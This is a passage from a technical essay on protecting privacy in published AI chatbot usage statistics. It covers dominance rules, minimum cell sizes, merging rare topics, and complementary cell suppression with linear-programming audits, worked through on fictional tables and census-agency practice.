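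t-closeness limits the distance between each group's distribution of the sensitive attribute and the distribution in the whole dataset to at most t. For categories with no natural order, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. In the virus example it is 0.49. On Island, the shares for coding, bankruptcy and health are 70.6%, 3.5% and 25.9%, against 72.2%, 3.0% and 24.9% in the whole table, so the distance is only about 0.016. If every Island conversation were about health, it would be 0.75.

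Both definitions require a list of sensitive attributes, and conversations don't come with one. A request to correct a letter may reveal the writer's immigration status, and a question about recipes may reveal an eating disorder. Clustering adds another problem. The algorithm groups similar conversations, so requiring each cluster to contain diverse topics would make the clusters useless.

Counting clusters can also make a group look more diverse than it is. Users in one village might fall into three clusters about negotiating with debt collectors, stopping a foreclosure and filing for bankruptcy. A neighbour would still conclude that these people are in financial trouble, even though a program would count three values. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in medical records, where a group might contain several diagnoses that are all stomach diseases.

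A strict t would also block findings that don't expose any particular person. According to the Economic Index report, coding makes up over half of Claude use in India and roughly a third worldwide. The distance is therefore about 0.17 or more, so a limit of 0.1 would block the comparison. A narrower check on tables with fixed labels would be a better use of these ideas. The publisher can list the topics it already considers sensitive, such as debt, illness, sexuality and immigration, and look for small, recognisable groups in which one of these topics accounts for most users. The check will miss any sensitive topic the publisher did not list.

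### When one account supplies most of a cell

A cell of 50 conversations might come from three accounts that contributed 40, 9 and 1. The cell passes a minimum of 50 conversations but mostly describes one person, a problem business statisticians call dominance.

The (n,k) rule treats a cell as unsafe if its n largest contributors supply more than k% of the total. This k is a percentage and is unrelated to the k in k-anonymity. With n = 1 and k = 75, the example fails because the largest account supplies 80%.

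The p% rule asks how well the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contribution. Let T be the total, and x₁ and x₂ the largest and second-largest contributions. The second contributor can subtract x₂ from T and use the result as an estimate of x₁. That estimate is too high by the sum of everyone else's contributions, T − x₁ − x₂. The cell is unsafe if this error is less than p% of the largest contribution:

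T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The owner of the second account would calculate 50 − 9 = 41, only 1 more than the true figure of 40. With p = 10, the error must be at least 4, so the cell fails.

For business data, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology prefers the p% rule or a close variant of it. If three firms contribute 45, 45 and 10 to a cell, an (n,k) rule with n = 2 and k = 85 withholds it because the two largest firms supply 90% of the total. But if either of those firms subtracted its own contribution from the total, it would estimate the other's at 55, which is 22% too high, so the p% rule with p = 10 would allow the cell. The committee advises agencies to keep the value of p confidential, because a reader who knew it could narrow down the figure in a withheld cell.

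Unlike competing firms, chatbot users can seldom do this subtraction, because they have usually never met and do not know how many of their own conversations the company sampled. The exact number of conversations is also rarely sensitive. The greater risk is that the cell's other statistics, or the cluster's description, will mainly reflect the dominant user. If a language model wrote the description from 50 summaries, as in the 2024 Clio design, 40 of the summaries in this example would come from one person.

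The p% rule can miss this risk. In the fictional company's South region, one shopkeeper had 20 of the 25 conversations about bankruptcy. Suppose the other five came from five different accounts. After removing the two largest contributions, 20 and 1, four conversations remain. That is more than 10% of 20, so the cell passes both the p% rule with p = 10 and a minimum of 5 accounts. An (n,k) rule with n = 1 and k = 50 would flag the cell. The (n,k) rule is cruder for turnover data, but it is probably better for chatbot data because it directly measures how much of a published result comes from one user.

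Minimums on both conversations and accounts don't limit the share of a cluster's conversations that comes from one account. A cluster that just met the Economic Index's minimums of 500 conversations and 250 accounts could contain 251 conversations from one account and one from each of the others. In a cluster of 5,000 conversations from 250 accounts, one account could supply 4,751, or 95%. Such extreme clusters are unlikely, but the company has the account data and can check for them.

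A publisher can also prevent much of the dominance by capping each user's contribution when it draws the sample. The Bing Copilot study took at most 20 conversations from each user, excluded users with fewer than 5, and required at least 50 users per country, so no user could supply more than about 7.5% of a country's conversations (20 of 265). But 20 conversations on one topic within a country could still all come from one person. A lower cap reduces this risk. For one of its samples, OpenAI took up to six messages per user, so any 60 messages in it must come from at least 10 users.

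A publisher can treat accounts it already knows belong to one person or organisation as a single contributor when applying both the account minimum and the dominance check. The Census Bureau does the same with a company's establishments.

### When readers know how the publisher generalised

Generalisation is supposed to hide exact values, but it may fail if readers know how the publisher chose the broader values. Suppose a company publishes ages in five-year bands and switches to ten-year bands only if the narrower ones don't achieve k = 2. It releases two records, both with the age 30–39. If both users had been 30 to 34, or both 35 to 39, the company would have used the narrower band, so there must be one user in each. A 32-year-old who recognises one record as their own therefore knows that the other user is between 35 and 39.

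Aloni Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, calls such attacks downcoding and proves that every hierarchical and minimal method of this kind is vulnerable to them. A hierarchical method replaces values according to a fixed scheme of nested categories, and a minimal one generalises no further than it must. The result covers k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness, and it holds even if the publisher treats every attribute as part of the quasi-identifier, which might seem the most cautious choice. However, the proof relies on specially constructed data, so it does not establish how much an intruder could recover from an ordinary dataset.

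Cohen also turned downcoding into an attack that singles out individual records, which the EDPB's isolation criterion is meant to rule out. In a separate, practical attack on a k-anonymised file of students on the online course platform edX, Cohen identified three students from LinkedIn profiles and found that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. The specialists who prepared the file had been trying to comply with American student privacy law.

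AI companies mostly publish counts, not generalised records, so Cohen's attacks do not apply directly. The reasoning still matters if a publisher merges small categories by a known rule. When a broader label replaces "anaesthesiologist", readers learn that the data contained fewer than 100 of them, which harms nobody. But if a publisher prints a zero for every disease that nobody in a region asked about, and merges a disease into a broader category only when a few people did, the missing label confirms that somebody asked. To avoid this, the publisher can choose its categories from population figures or an earlier dataset before looking at the counts it will release.

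### Choosing a minimum for conversational data

Minimum counts suit conversational data better than k-anonymity does because a publisher can apply them without first deciding which details might identify someone. The fictional company could require every cell in its finished tables to contain at least 10 accounts, with no account supplying more than half of the cell's conversations. South's bankruptcy cell would fail both requirements.

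A minimum of ten accounts may be enough for a topic like swimming but seems low for bankruptcy. Anthropic already accepts that a group of twenty can be too small for some topics. A publisher could set a higher minimum, perhaps 50 or 100 accounts, for topics on its sensitive list. It should set these minimums before it sees the results, when it will be less tempted to lower them to keep an interesting cell. After outside testers linked a cluster in the 2026 pilot to a popular open-source project, Anthropic said it would raise its minimum number of users "substantially" in future studies, and called this the most effective remedy.

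Higher minimums remove more detail, especially from tables with many categories. ATLAS has only about 24 interactions per combination of task and country, so a minimum of 100 users would remove most of its cells. The remaining cells would come mainly from large, rich countries and common tasks. A researcher studying small languages or rare diseases would have almost no data left, although users who raise those topics may also be the easiest to recognise.

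No fixed minimum guarantees privacy. If the minimum is 10 and an intruder knows that nine particular accounts are in a cell, the cell's appearance reveals that it contains at least one more. An intruder can arrange this by creating the nine accounts. *PriPeARL* points out that a higher minimum only increases the number of fake accounts needed. Under differential privacy, a publisher derives the minimum from ε and δ and compares it with a noisy count, which limits how much anyone can learn from whether the cell appears.

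## Handling rare topics

The fictional company's table has 3 conversations about bankruptcy on Island, below the minimum of 10 for publication. The company has three choices. It can coarsen its categories, for example by combining bankruptcy and health under "Personal advice". Island would then have a count of 25, but readers could no longer tell the two topics apart in any region. It can merge Island with South, which would give the combined region 28 bankruptcy conversations but remove Island from the table. Or it can drop the cell, but readers could still recover the number by subtraction unless the company also hid other figures.

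Merging small topics into an "other" row protects people only if the row combines several topics and meets the minimum itself. It would not help here because bankruptcy is the only small topic, so the row would hold the same 3 conversations.

### How census agencies treat rare values

In *Census 2021 Outputs*, Blanchard imagines a British census that asks about pets and finds that only one household in an area has an elephant. In the fixed tables of earlier censuses, the Office for National Statistics might have grouped elephants with hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses. But the 2021 census let users build their own tables, so an intruder could cross type of pet with every other question in turn and assemble the household's whole record. Rare chatbot topics carry the same risk if a publisher breaks them down by language, region and user mood, so the publisher has to merge a rare topic into a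 broader category in every table where it appears.

*Disclosure Avoidance Practices and Research at the U.S. Census Bureau* sets out the fixed rules the Bureau followed for files of individual records from the 2000 census. The Bureau identified an area only if at least 100,000 people lived there. It kept a category, such as an occupation, only if at least 10,000 people nationwide belonged to it, and otherwise used a broader one. It also top-coded numbers such as age and income, replacing the highest values with a ceiling. For a question that applied to everyone, the top group had to include at least 0.5% of all cases. A chatbot company could similarly top-code conversation lengths, publishing "more than 200 messages" instead of 1,914.

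The bureau also allowed less detail for smaller places. In an online system for building tables, users could choose a long list of categories for a large area, but a request for a small area was unlikely to be approved unless it used a short list. Similarly, a chatbot company could publish hundreds of topics for a whole country and only seven for an island.

Coarser categories always remove detail but may not add much protection. In *A Case Study of the Impact of Statistical Disclosure Control*, Elliot and Purdam (2003) asked 23 researchers who had published work using samples of the 1991 British census how 29 possible changes would affect that work. For some changes, Elliot and Purdam also estimated the probability that an intruder who found a unique match had found the right person.

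| Change | Reduction in that probability | Authors whose analysis it would not affect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occupation, from 73 categories to 9 | 54% | 70% |
| Age, from single years to five-year bands | 25% | 61% |
| Age, from single years to ten-year bands | 27% | 22% |
| Country of birth, from 42 categories to 2 | 7% | 57% |

In one small study, ten-year age bands gave hardly more protection than five-year bands and affected far more of the research. These figures apply only to that study's dataset, but a publisher could run the same comparison on its own topics before choosing a level of detail.

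Most people in the British census were born in Britain, so using broader categories for country of birth changed few records and barely moved the average risk. But the few people affected may be the easiest to recognise, and the EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone, not just on average.

### Coarsening and merging in AI releases

OpenAI's classifier gives each message one of 24 detailed labels, which OpenAI combined into seven topics in the first version of Signals. "Practical Guidance" includes both tutoring and questions about health, fitness and beauty, while "Self-expression" combines relationships with greetings and games. For work activities, OpenAI keeps the categories of an official American list but, citing privacy and robustness, groups the rare ones into a row called "Other IWA" (intermediate work activity). Readers can see how large the row is but not which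 activities it contains.

OpenAI also has an "Other/Unknown" topic, which combines subjects missing from its list, questions about the chatbot itself and messages too unclear to classify. Readers cannot tell from its size what share of messages are about unusual subjects. Separate rows for "not on the list" and "unclear" would solve this, provided each met the minimum size for publication.

Clusters are harder to merge because no official list shows which ones belong together. Anthropic merges clusters that fall below its minimums, and warns that some published clusters therefore combine distinct activities. It also describes dropping undersized clusters, presumably those it cannot merge.

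Merging small clusters can repair a clustering algorithm's mistake. Suppose a sample contains 120 conversations about contesting a will, which the algorithm splits into three clusters of 40 because the summaries use different words. If the publisher requires at least 50 conversations per cluster, dropping small clusters would lose the whole topic, while merging the three would restore it. But if the publisher merges one of them with 40 conversations about adoption papers, readers may mistake the resulting cluster of 80 about "family legal documents" for a single activity. The publisher could prevent this by marking merged clusters and, where possible, merging only those that share a parent in its hierarchy.

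### Few conversations in the sample, many in the population

If a topic needs at least 50 conversations to be published, a sample of 250,000 conversations, as in Anthropic's pilot studies, would be expected to hide any topic rarer than 1 in 5,000. The cutoff is not sharp, because the number of conversations on a topic varies by chance between samples. If conversations are sampled independently, a topic with a true share of 1 in 4,000 would reach 50 about 95% of the time, one at 1 in 5,000 about half the time, and one at 1 in 6,250 about 7% of the time. A topic near the cutoff can therefore disappear from one release to the next even if users' habits have not changed.

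At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, even a cluster of 12 conversations represents about 12,000 in the full traffic, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6,000 to 21,000. Some people may have had several of these conversations, but if the 12 sampled conversations all come from different accounts, a handful of heavy users is unlikely to account for the topic.

The Census Bureau's 10,000-person rule applies to the population, not the sample. A chatbot company could likewise apply its minimum to the estimated number of users in its full traffic. This would be reasonable for a fixed label, although a figure based on 12 conversations would be imprecise. It would be riskier for a cluster, because a description written from 12 conversations might include a detail that only one user mentioned.

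### Large clusters that identify people by subject

A cluster can also be far above the minimum size and still expose a small group. Suppose 5,000 people worldwide have a certain disease, and half of them each have 40 conversations about it during a study, for a total of 100,000. A sample of 1 in 1,000 would contain about 100 of those conversations, from nearly 100 accounts, so the cluster would easily pass a minimum of 50 accounts. If its description reported that patients were asking how to hide their symptoms at work, any employer who knew that an employee had the disease would have reason to suspect that employee of hiding symptoms.

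Villages and workplaces are less likely to appear in such a thin sample. If 200 employees of a factory each had 40 conversations about its closure, the sample would contain only about 8 of these conversations. But a narrow study might sample one conversation in ten, which would include about 800 of them, from nearly all 200 employees.

Raising the minimum number of users would remove some of these clusters, along with many harmless ones. It would not identify the dangerous ones, because the danger depends on how many people in the world fit the description, not how many users are in the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system might expose communities in this way.

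To find clusters that could identify someone, a reviewer has to estimate how many people fit each description. The reviewer can check the details against disease registries, population figures, company reports and local news. A language model could make the first estimate, but it may not account for facts such as only one town in the country having a certain kind of factory, so someone should check the estimate against public sources. If the group is too small, the publisher can broaden the topic. For example, "Managing a long-term illness at work" would keep much of the finding without naming the disease.

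Anthropic's outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, which showed that a search of this kind can work. If they had identified a small employer or a rare disease instead, they could have exposed everyone connected with it. Anthropic plans to use the testers' method on future releases before publishing them, and to change how its model writes descriptions so that they repeat distinctive wording less often.

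The Census Bureau also checks the size of the group itself. In one set of detailed tables from the 2000 census, it published data on a race, ancestry or ethnicity in an area only if at least 100 people in that group lived there. That number is too low for sensitive chatbot topics, since Tamkin and colleagues regard a village of 100 people as small enough to identify.

### Records that stand out everywhere

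Merging regions does not hide someone who is unusual in the whole country. A sample might contain only one 43-year-old Welsh-speaking plumber in Leeds, but many people would match if the publisher removed the city. A 24-year-old grandmother might be the only one in the sample even after the publisher removed it.

Census researchers call the grandmother's record a special unique. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a record that is unique in the sample on a set of attributes and also on a smaller subset of them. It reports that special uniques are more likely than other unique records to be unique in the population. The Special Uniques Detection Algorithm (SUDA) finds the smallest combinations of attributes that make each record unique. A record is riskier if these combinations are small and numerous. British statisticians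 used the program to find high-risk records in a sample from the 2001 census. The US Census Bureau looked for households that remained unique even across very large areas and swapped each with a household elsewhere.

A chatbot company could run the same kind of search on its internal table of facets, which has one row for each conversation, and coarsen the unusual value before making public tables. A program like SUDA cannot search free text this way because the text has no fixed list of attributes, but a reviewer can apply the same idea to a cluster description by removing one detail at a time. If the description still identifies the same small group without the country and the language, merging countries will not help, and the publisher has to remove or broaden the unusual detail.

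### Who disappears from public data

All three choices remove information about small groups in particular. In Elliot and Purdam's survey, 52% of authors expected no effect from reducing ethnic group from ten categories to four, while 35% expected a severe one. Their answers mostly depended on whether ethnicity was a major part of their research. A publisher that asks only its typical readers may therefore be told that a change doesn't matter.

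Iscenko and colleagues found 143 languages with enough use of Google's chatbots to pass the privacy minimums, which they say underestimates the true diversity. Their maps of work-related use omit countries with fewer than a million people. The largest occupations missing from their data include fast-food cooks and short-term substitute teachers. They note that such workers may not use AI, or may use it too little to pass the minimum. Readers cannot tell which explanation is correct, though a government deciding whether to fund training for those workers would need to know.

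Minimums can also affect headline findings. Iscenko and colleagues counted a task as using AI only if at least 25 users in the sample had attempted it. They concluded that workers in the median occupation with any observed use used AI for about a fifth of its tasks. A lower minimum would raise that figure. They warn that differences in sampling and their stricter privacy rules make their results hard to compare with Anthropic's.

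A publisher should report how much its rules removed. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic reported that its manual review redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of clusters and about 3% to 4.3% of conversations, depending on the study. Reporting the same two percentages for clusters below the minimum would show how much rare use is missing, and a breakdown by language would show whether the loss falls mainly on small languages.

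### Rare but serious misuse

Some rare uses matter because they are dangerous. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot find rare but consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They also warn that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent, so the absence of a cluster about building weapons is not evidence that nobody asked about them.

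For its own safety investigations, Anthropic ran Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the audit that removes private information. Only a small number of authorised staff could see the results, which could be linked to individual accounts. In one case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to users who were reselling access to Claude. A public release might have omitted the cluster containing these accounts because there were too few of them. Even without the minimums, clustering is unsuitable for finding isolated incidents, because a single dangerous conversation can end up in a large cluster of ordinary ones. Finding such conversations requires tools that examine each one separately.

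Keeping the safety runs separate from the public analysis is sensible, because only safety staff need to identify accounts. But the privacy protections of the public release do not apply to the safety runs, so users have to rely on the company's access controls. Anthropic's threat model for published data does not cover internal use.

### Restricted access for researchers

Census agencies can also make rare groups available for study by restricting access to the data. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the Census*, agencies can limit what they collect, what they release and who may see it. For data too detailed to publish, the bureau runs secure research centres (eight in 2005). Researchers submit a proposal that names the data they need and the kind of results they want to publish, and the work must benefit the bureau. They take on the same legal duty of confidentiality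 as bureau employees and work at a centre, and the bureau checks their results for disclosure before release. Hawala (2003), in *Microdata Disclosure Protection Research and Experiences at the US Census Bureau*, gives the penalties for a breach as a fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both.

Under a stricter arrangement, researchers never see the records. They submit a program, the agency runs it on its own computers, and they receive the results only if the results are safe. *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) calls this remote execution.

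Anthropic's 2026 pilot worked in much the same way. The research groups tested their questions on WildChat, and Anthropic then ran them on Claude conversations and reviewed the results. But Anthropic later published exactly the outputs the groups had received, so the researchers saw no small clusters that were missing from the public data. Google does keep a more detailed dataset, but allows only a small team of researchers to use it.

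A company could add a second level of access for outside researchers, with a smaller minimum cluster size and more detail on small languages and countries. A linguist could then study how Faroese speakers use a chatbot, and a doctor could study questions about a rare disease. Anything they published would still have to meet the public minimums, so some findings would have to stay general.

The protection would also be weaker than at a census research centre, because a private company can enforce a contract but cannot make a breach a crime. A specialist in a rare disease may know many of the patients and recognise one by accident, which Elliot and colleagues call spontaneous recognition. The company would also have to decide which researchers to admit. For its pilot, Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, which was reasonable for a first trial. For a permanent programme, an outside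 panel could select the researchers, so that the company could not exclude its critics.

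## Suppressing small cells so that totals do not reveal them

If the fictional chatbot company keeps all its topics and regions, it has to hide the count of 3 for conversations about bankruptcy on Island. Statisticians call this primary suppression. Readers can still work out the hidden number if only that cell is blank, because the bankruptcy row shows 40 for North, 25 for South and a total of 68, and 68 − 40 − 25 = 3. The Island column gives the same answer, since 85 − 60 − 22 = 3.

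The company could instead leave out all the totals. Readers could then no longer find the hidden counts by subtraction, but they also could not find out how many people asked about bankruptcy overall. In *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of their handbook, Hundepool and colleagues explain that agencies hide additional cells (called complementary or secondary suppression) mainly to keep the totals, because totals for large groups are often the most important figures they publish.

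Suppose the company also hides South bankruptcy. Readers can then learn from the row only that the two hidden cells add up to 28, but they can still work out the 3 from the Island column. If the company hides Island health to prevent this, readers can recover that cell from the health row (572 − 310 − 240 = 22) and then work out the 3 as before. The company therefore has to hide South health too.

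| Topic | North | South | Island | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding help | 900 | 700 | 60 | 1,660 |
| Bankruptcy advice | 40 | hidden | hidden | 68 |
| Health questions | 310 | hidden | hidden | 572 |
| Total | 1,250 | 965 | 85 | 2,300 |

Readers can still write the four hidden cells in terms of one unknown. If Island bankruptcy is x, then:

- South bankruptcy is 68 − 40 − x = 28 − x.
- Island health is 85 − 60 − x = 25 − x.
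- South health is 965 − 700 − (28 − x) = 237 + x.

The health row adds no information, because (25 − x) + (237 + x) equals 262 for any x. The only other constraint is that no count can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 25. Hundepool and colleagues call this range the feasibility interval.

### Choosing the extra cells

In this table, the company needs at least three extra cells, which form a rectangle with Island bankruptcy. There are four such rectangles.

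| Extra cells hidden | Conversations in them | Possible values for Island bankruptcy |
|---|---:|---:|
| South bankruptcy, Island health, South health | 287 | 0 to 25 |
| North bankruptcy, Island health, North health | 372 | 0 to 25 |
| South bankruptcy, Island coding, South coding | 785 | 0 to 28 |
| North bankruptcy, Island coding, North coding | 1,000 | 0 to 43 |

The general method is to give every cell a weight, decide how wide the interval around each sensitive cell must be, and find the set of extra cells with the lowest total weight that can be hidden to achieve those widths. If a cell's weight is the number of conversations it contains, the top row of the table is the best choice. But if the company wanted the interval to reach at least 30, it would have to hide North's coding figure, the largest in the table.

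The penalty assigned to hiding each cell affects which cells are hidden. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's 2005 report, notes that programs that minimise the sum of the hidden values tend to hide many small cells, and that analysts do not generally consider this the best result. In AI usage data, the small cells are mostly rare topics and small places. A publisher that wants to keep these cells can set a higher penalty for hiding them.

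Readers can always work out the sum of the hidden cells in a row or column, so some cells make poor complements. A zero is useless, because the sum still equals the sensitive count. A small cell can also fail, because the sum may be below the company's minimum of 10. If South bankruptcy had been 4, for example, readers would have learned that South and Island together had only 7 conversations about bankruptcy.

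The company also has to check that each of these sums comes from enough distinct accounts. Readers know that 25 Island conversations were about either bankruptcy or health, and one person may well have asked about both. The Census Bureau similarly counts a company's establishments as one contributor.

It is tempting to assume that two hidden cells in every row and column will always be enough. In this larger fictional table, that rule fails:

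| Topic | North | South | Island | Coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | hidden | hidden | hidden | shown |
| Divorce | hidden | hidden | shown | shown |
| Illness | shown | shown | hidden | hidden |
| Visas | shown | shown | hidden | hidden |

Suppose a reader subtracts the visible cells from the totals and finds that the hidden cells in the bankruptcy and divorce rows add up to 120, while those in the North and South columns add up to 116. The two rows contain the same four hidden cells as the two columns, plus the Island bankruptcy cell, which must therefore be 4.

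### Auditing the result

A publisher can catch such mistakes by finding the smallest and largest value that each hidden cell could have. The usual tool is linear programming, a method for finding the minimum or maximum of a quantity subject to linear equations and limits. The equations are the table's rows and columns, and the limits are whatever readers already know, such as that counts cannot be negative. The program runs twice for each hidden cell. For the company's table, it would give these results:

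| Hidden cell | True count | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Island bankruptcy | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| South bankruptcy | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Island health | 22 | 0 | 25 |
| South health | 240 | 237 | 262 |

If a cell's minimum and maximum are equal, the table reveals it exactly. The Federal Committee also tells auditors to look for limits that are too close together or too close to the true value. The South health cell has a fairly narrow range for its size, but that doesn't matter because the company hid it only to protect another cell.

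There is no agreed width for the range of values that readers can work out for a suppressed count. For tables whose only safety rule is a minimum count, Hundepool and colleagues recommend a protection level of zero, which means that the publisher only has to keep readers from working out the exact count. A range of 2 to 4 for Island bankruptcy would meet that standard, but it would confirm that a few islanders had asked. For sensitive topics, the company could require the range to include zero and extend above the minimum count of 10. Readers then couldn't tell whether anyone had asked or whether the group was small. The range of 0 to 25 meets both conditions.

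Readers who know the suppression rule can narrow the range a little. At least one of the four cells must have been below 10, or the company would have hidden nothing. This rules out 10 to 15 for Island bankruptcy, because with any of those values all four cells would be at least 10. If the company prints zeros, readers can also rule out 0 and 25, leaving 1 to 9 and 16 to 24. Readers would then know that somebody on Island had asked about bankruptcy, so the company should be willing to hide zeros too.

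Agencies keep the numbers in their suppression rules secret because readers could use them to work out a suppressed value. In an example from the Federal Committee, an agency protects a cell by making sure that readers cannot estimate it to within 20%. A reader who knows the 20% figure and calculates that the cell lies between 80 and 120 can conclude that it is exactly 100. Publishing a minimum count of 10 reveals much less, so a chatbot company can publish its minimum but keep secret how wide the interval must be.

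An audit accounts only for what the publisher assumes readers already know. If somebody on Island knows that at least 20 of the 85 conversations were about health, that person can narrow the range for bankruptcy from 0–25 to 0–5. The company also has to keep all four cells hidden in every other table that includes them.

### Why agencies settle for a good pattern

The fictional company's table has eight other inner cells, so there are only 256 possible sets of extra cells to suppress, and a computer can try them all. A table of 24 topics by 50 states has 1,200 cells and more than 10³⁶⁰ possible sets. *Data Security Equals Graph Connectivity* proves that finding the smallest set that protects a table is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to find one in a reasonable time for every large table. *Total Protection of Analytic Invariant Information in Cross Tabulated Tables* contains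 a similar proof, but also a fast test of whether a proposed pattern gives enough protection.

Agencies therefore often accept a pattern that is safe but hides more than necessary. Statistics Canada and the US Census Bureau have had software for choosing the extra cells since the 1970s. According to the Federal Committee, such programs usually protect one sensitive cell at a time, starting with the most sensitive. The extra cells they hide to protect one sensitive cell may become unnecessary once they hide others to protect a later one, and some programs make a second pass to restore them.

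European agencies developed a program called τ-ARGUS (tau-Argus), which offers several methods for choosing which cells to hide. One searches for the best pattern for the whole table, which is practical only for fairly small tables. Another splits a table with nested categories into smaller tables and solves each separately. If it hides a cell that also appears in another of these tables, it protects that table again. The quick "hypercube" method looks for a box of cells with the sensitive cell at one corner and hides all the corners. With two variables, the box is a rectangle, like the one in the company's table.

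The federal Subcommittee on Updating Statistical Methods for Safeguarding Protected Data has since revised the Federal Committee's report, Working Paper 22, and renamed it the Data Protection Toolkit. The toolkit adds automated tools, templates and statistical code that a chatbot company can build on.

Even good software can leave a table with many blanks. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) report in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* that suppression removes about 60% of roughly 3.6 million statistics in the main American census of employment and wages, and that this protects businesses only against an attacker who uses linear algebra and has no outside data. Employment and wage figures are harder to protect than counts because one large employer can dominate a cell. But the tables resemble detailed AI usage data in that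 they divide a long, nested list of industries by state and county.

### Percentages, hierarchies and crossed facets

Some AI releases contain totals that are easy to overlook. Anthropic gives the example of a facet that records user frustration in a cluster of 100 conversations. If the company reports that 70% were "low" and 29% "medium", readers can work out that the remaining conversation was "high", even if it suppresses that category. The percentages must sum to 100 because the facet puts every conversation into exactly one category.

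Rounding helps only in larger clusters. If the cluster had 1,000 conversations and Anthropic rounded to whole percentages, "low" could be anything from 69.5% to 70.5% and "medium" from 28.5% to 29.5%. "High" could then be anywhere from 0 to 2%, or up to 20 conversations. In a cluster of 100, each percentage point is one conversation, so rounding hides nothing.

Hiding "medium" as well would still let readers work out that the two categories together made up 30%. A combined row labelled "medium or high, 30%" would give the same information more clearly.

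A hierarchy of topics creates totals at every level. Suppose a parent topic has 180 conversations, and the three clusters published under it have 70, 60 and 44. The other 6 must have been in clusters the publisher removed. If it removed only one, readers can work out that cluster's exact size and general subject. The 2024 Clio design drops small clusters before building the hierarchy, which avoids this problem if the parent totals include only the clusters that remain. But if reviewers later remove a cluster because of its description, the publisher has to recalculate the totals above it.

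Geographic totals can also reveal hidden figures. If a publisher releases a national total and the figures for all but one state, readers can find the missing figure by subtraction. Even if a publisher hides dozens of small countries, a regional total can reveal the figure for a country that is the only one hidden in its region.

Crossing more facets increases the number of extra cells that must be suppressed to protect a small one. With topic and region, an isolated small cell needs at least three others suppressed. If the company adds language, and also publishes every table that readers could get by adding up over one facet, the smallest pattern is a box with eight corners, so seven extra cells must be suppressed. With four facets the number is 15. Several sensitive cells can share complements, so the total loss is not always that high, but the fast methods for two-way tables don't work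 with three or more facets. The US Department of Education warns that suppression is difficult to perform correctly in large tables with many dimensions.

*Persuasive Privacy* (2026) gives a formal guarantee for a rule that hides every count below a threshold, but it analyzes each cell separately and leaves the effect of published totals to future work. A company that publishes totals therefore cannot rely on this guarantee alone.

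Another approach to nested tables is to change small counts instead of hiding them. *iLBA* (2026) describes software for releasing the most detailed table together with all the tables built from it. The software changes small counts so that every published figure, at every level, is either zero or at least the minimum. This leaves no blanks for readers to work out from the totals, but it makes some of the published numbers wrong.

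### Whether a recovered count is harmful

Anthropic knows that readers can sometimes recover a suppressed count, but regards this as harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. In the frustration example, readers learn that one user was very frustrated but cannot tell who it was.

Other institutions protect the count itself. Duke University's *Cell Size Suppression Requirements* for health data apply whether or not anyone could identify the patient. They forbid researchers to share small counts with unauthorised people, whether as a number, a percentage or a range. Researchers must also hide any other cells that readers could use to calculate a small count, even if those cells are in another table or paper. Breaking the rules can lead to fines and loss of access to the data.

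Many census agencies are similarly strict, although Hundepool and colleagues describe identification by itself as a relatively low risk. *Frequency tables*, another chapter of their handbook, shows how identification can lead to the disclosure of new information. A table of 70 people by sex and marital status includes one single woman, which tells her neighbours little they did not know. But a more detailed table adds working hours for the same people and reveals that she works 15 hours a week or less. An agency that hides the small count does not have to predict which later table will make it dangerous. It also avoids alarming people who see a 1 in a table and conclude that nobody is protecting them.

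According to the Federal Committee, agencies generally make an exception for the number of businesses in a cell, which they do not treat as sensitive because so much about businesses is already public. Agencies therefore also consider what a count could reveal, which makes Anthropic's position less unusual than it first appears.

The position is reasonable for the frustration example. A model judged the user's mood from the text of a conversation, and no neighbour could have observed it. The conversation also came from a random sample, so nobody knows whose conversations were included.

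Leaving a small cell recoverable is harder to defend when it concerns facts that other people can see. Suppose the percentages are the same, but the cluster is about leaving a religious community and the facet is region. If 70% of the conversations came from North and 29% from South, the one remaining conversation came from Island. If Island has only one congregation, its members now know that somebody there may be thinking of leaving, and they may start asking who. Anthropic would count this as a disclosure about a small group, but to catch it, its reviewers would have to notice that the count was recoverable and know how many congregations Island has.

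A safer rule would treat every recoverable small count as a failure if the facet describes something outsiders can observe, such as place, language or occupation. Reviewers could still allow exceptions for facets like frustration. The audit program can list the recoverable cells, so nobody would have to find them by eye. In the religious example, the company could fix the problem with a small change, by reporting that 30% of the conversations came from outside North.

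### Fixed tables and clusters

Suppression works best for a small table with fixed categories. The visible figures stay exact, readers can see where something is missing, and the publisher can audit every cell. But the fictional company had to hide four of its nine inner cells, containing 290 of its 2,300 conversations, to protect three. That is acceptable if readers mainly want the totals and the coding figures. If they want to compare health questions between regions, the company would do better with a different suppression pattern or broader topics.

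Suppression works poorly for sparse tables. When most cells in a row are below the minimum, hiding only those cells may stop readers from calculating any of them exactly, but their sum may still be small enough to narrow down their values. If three hidden cells add up to 5, none of them can be larger than 5, and readers know that at least one person asked about the topic. To prevent this, the company would have to hide larger cells as well, until little of the row was left. A table of ATLAS tasks by country would have many such rows.

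A list of clusters needs complementary suppression less often than a fixed table does. Dropping a cluster removes its name along with its count, whereas a blank cell in a table still shows what the missing conversations were about. Publishers also often give no complete total for the list. Anthropic gives only rounded sample sizes for its 2026 pilot, so readers can't subtract the published clusters to find the exact size of a missing one.

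The same problem arises when the publisher divides a cluster by a fixed facet, as in the frustration example. The cluster's size is the total, and its percentages are a row of cells. A publisher could audit these rows automatically for every cluster, including large ones, because even a cluster of 5,000 conversations can have a category with only one.

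## Protecting tables that overlap or are published repeatedly

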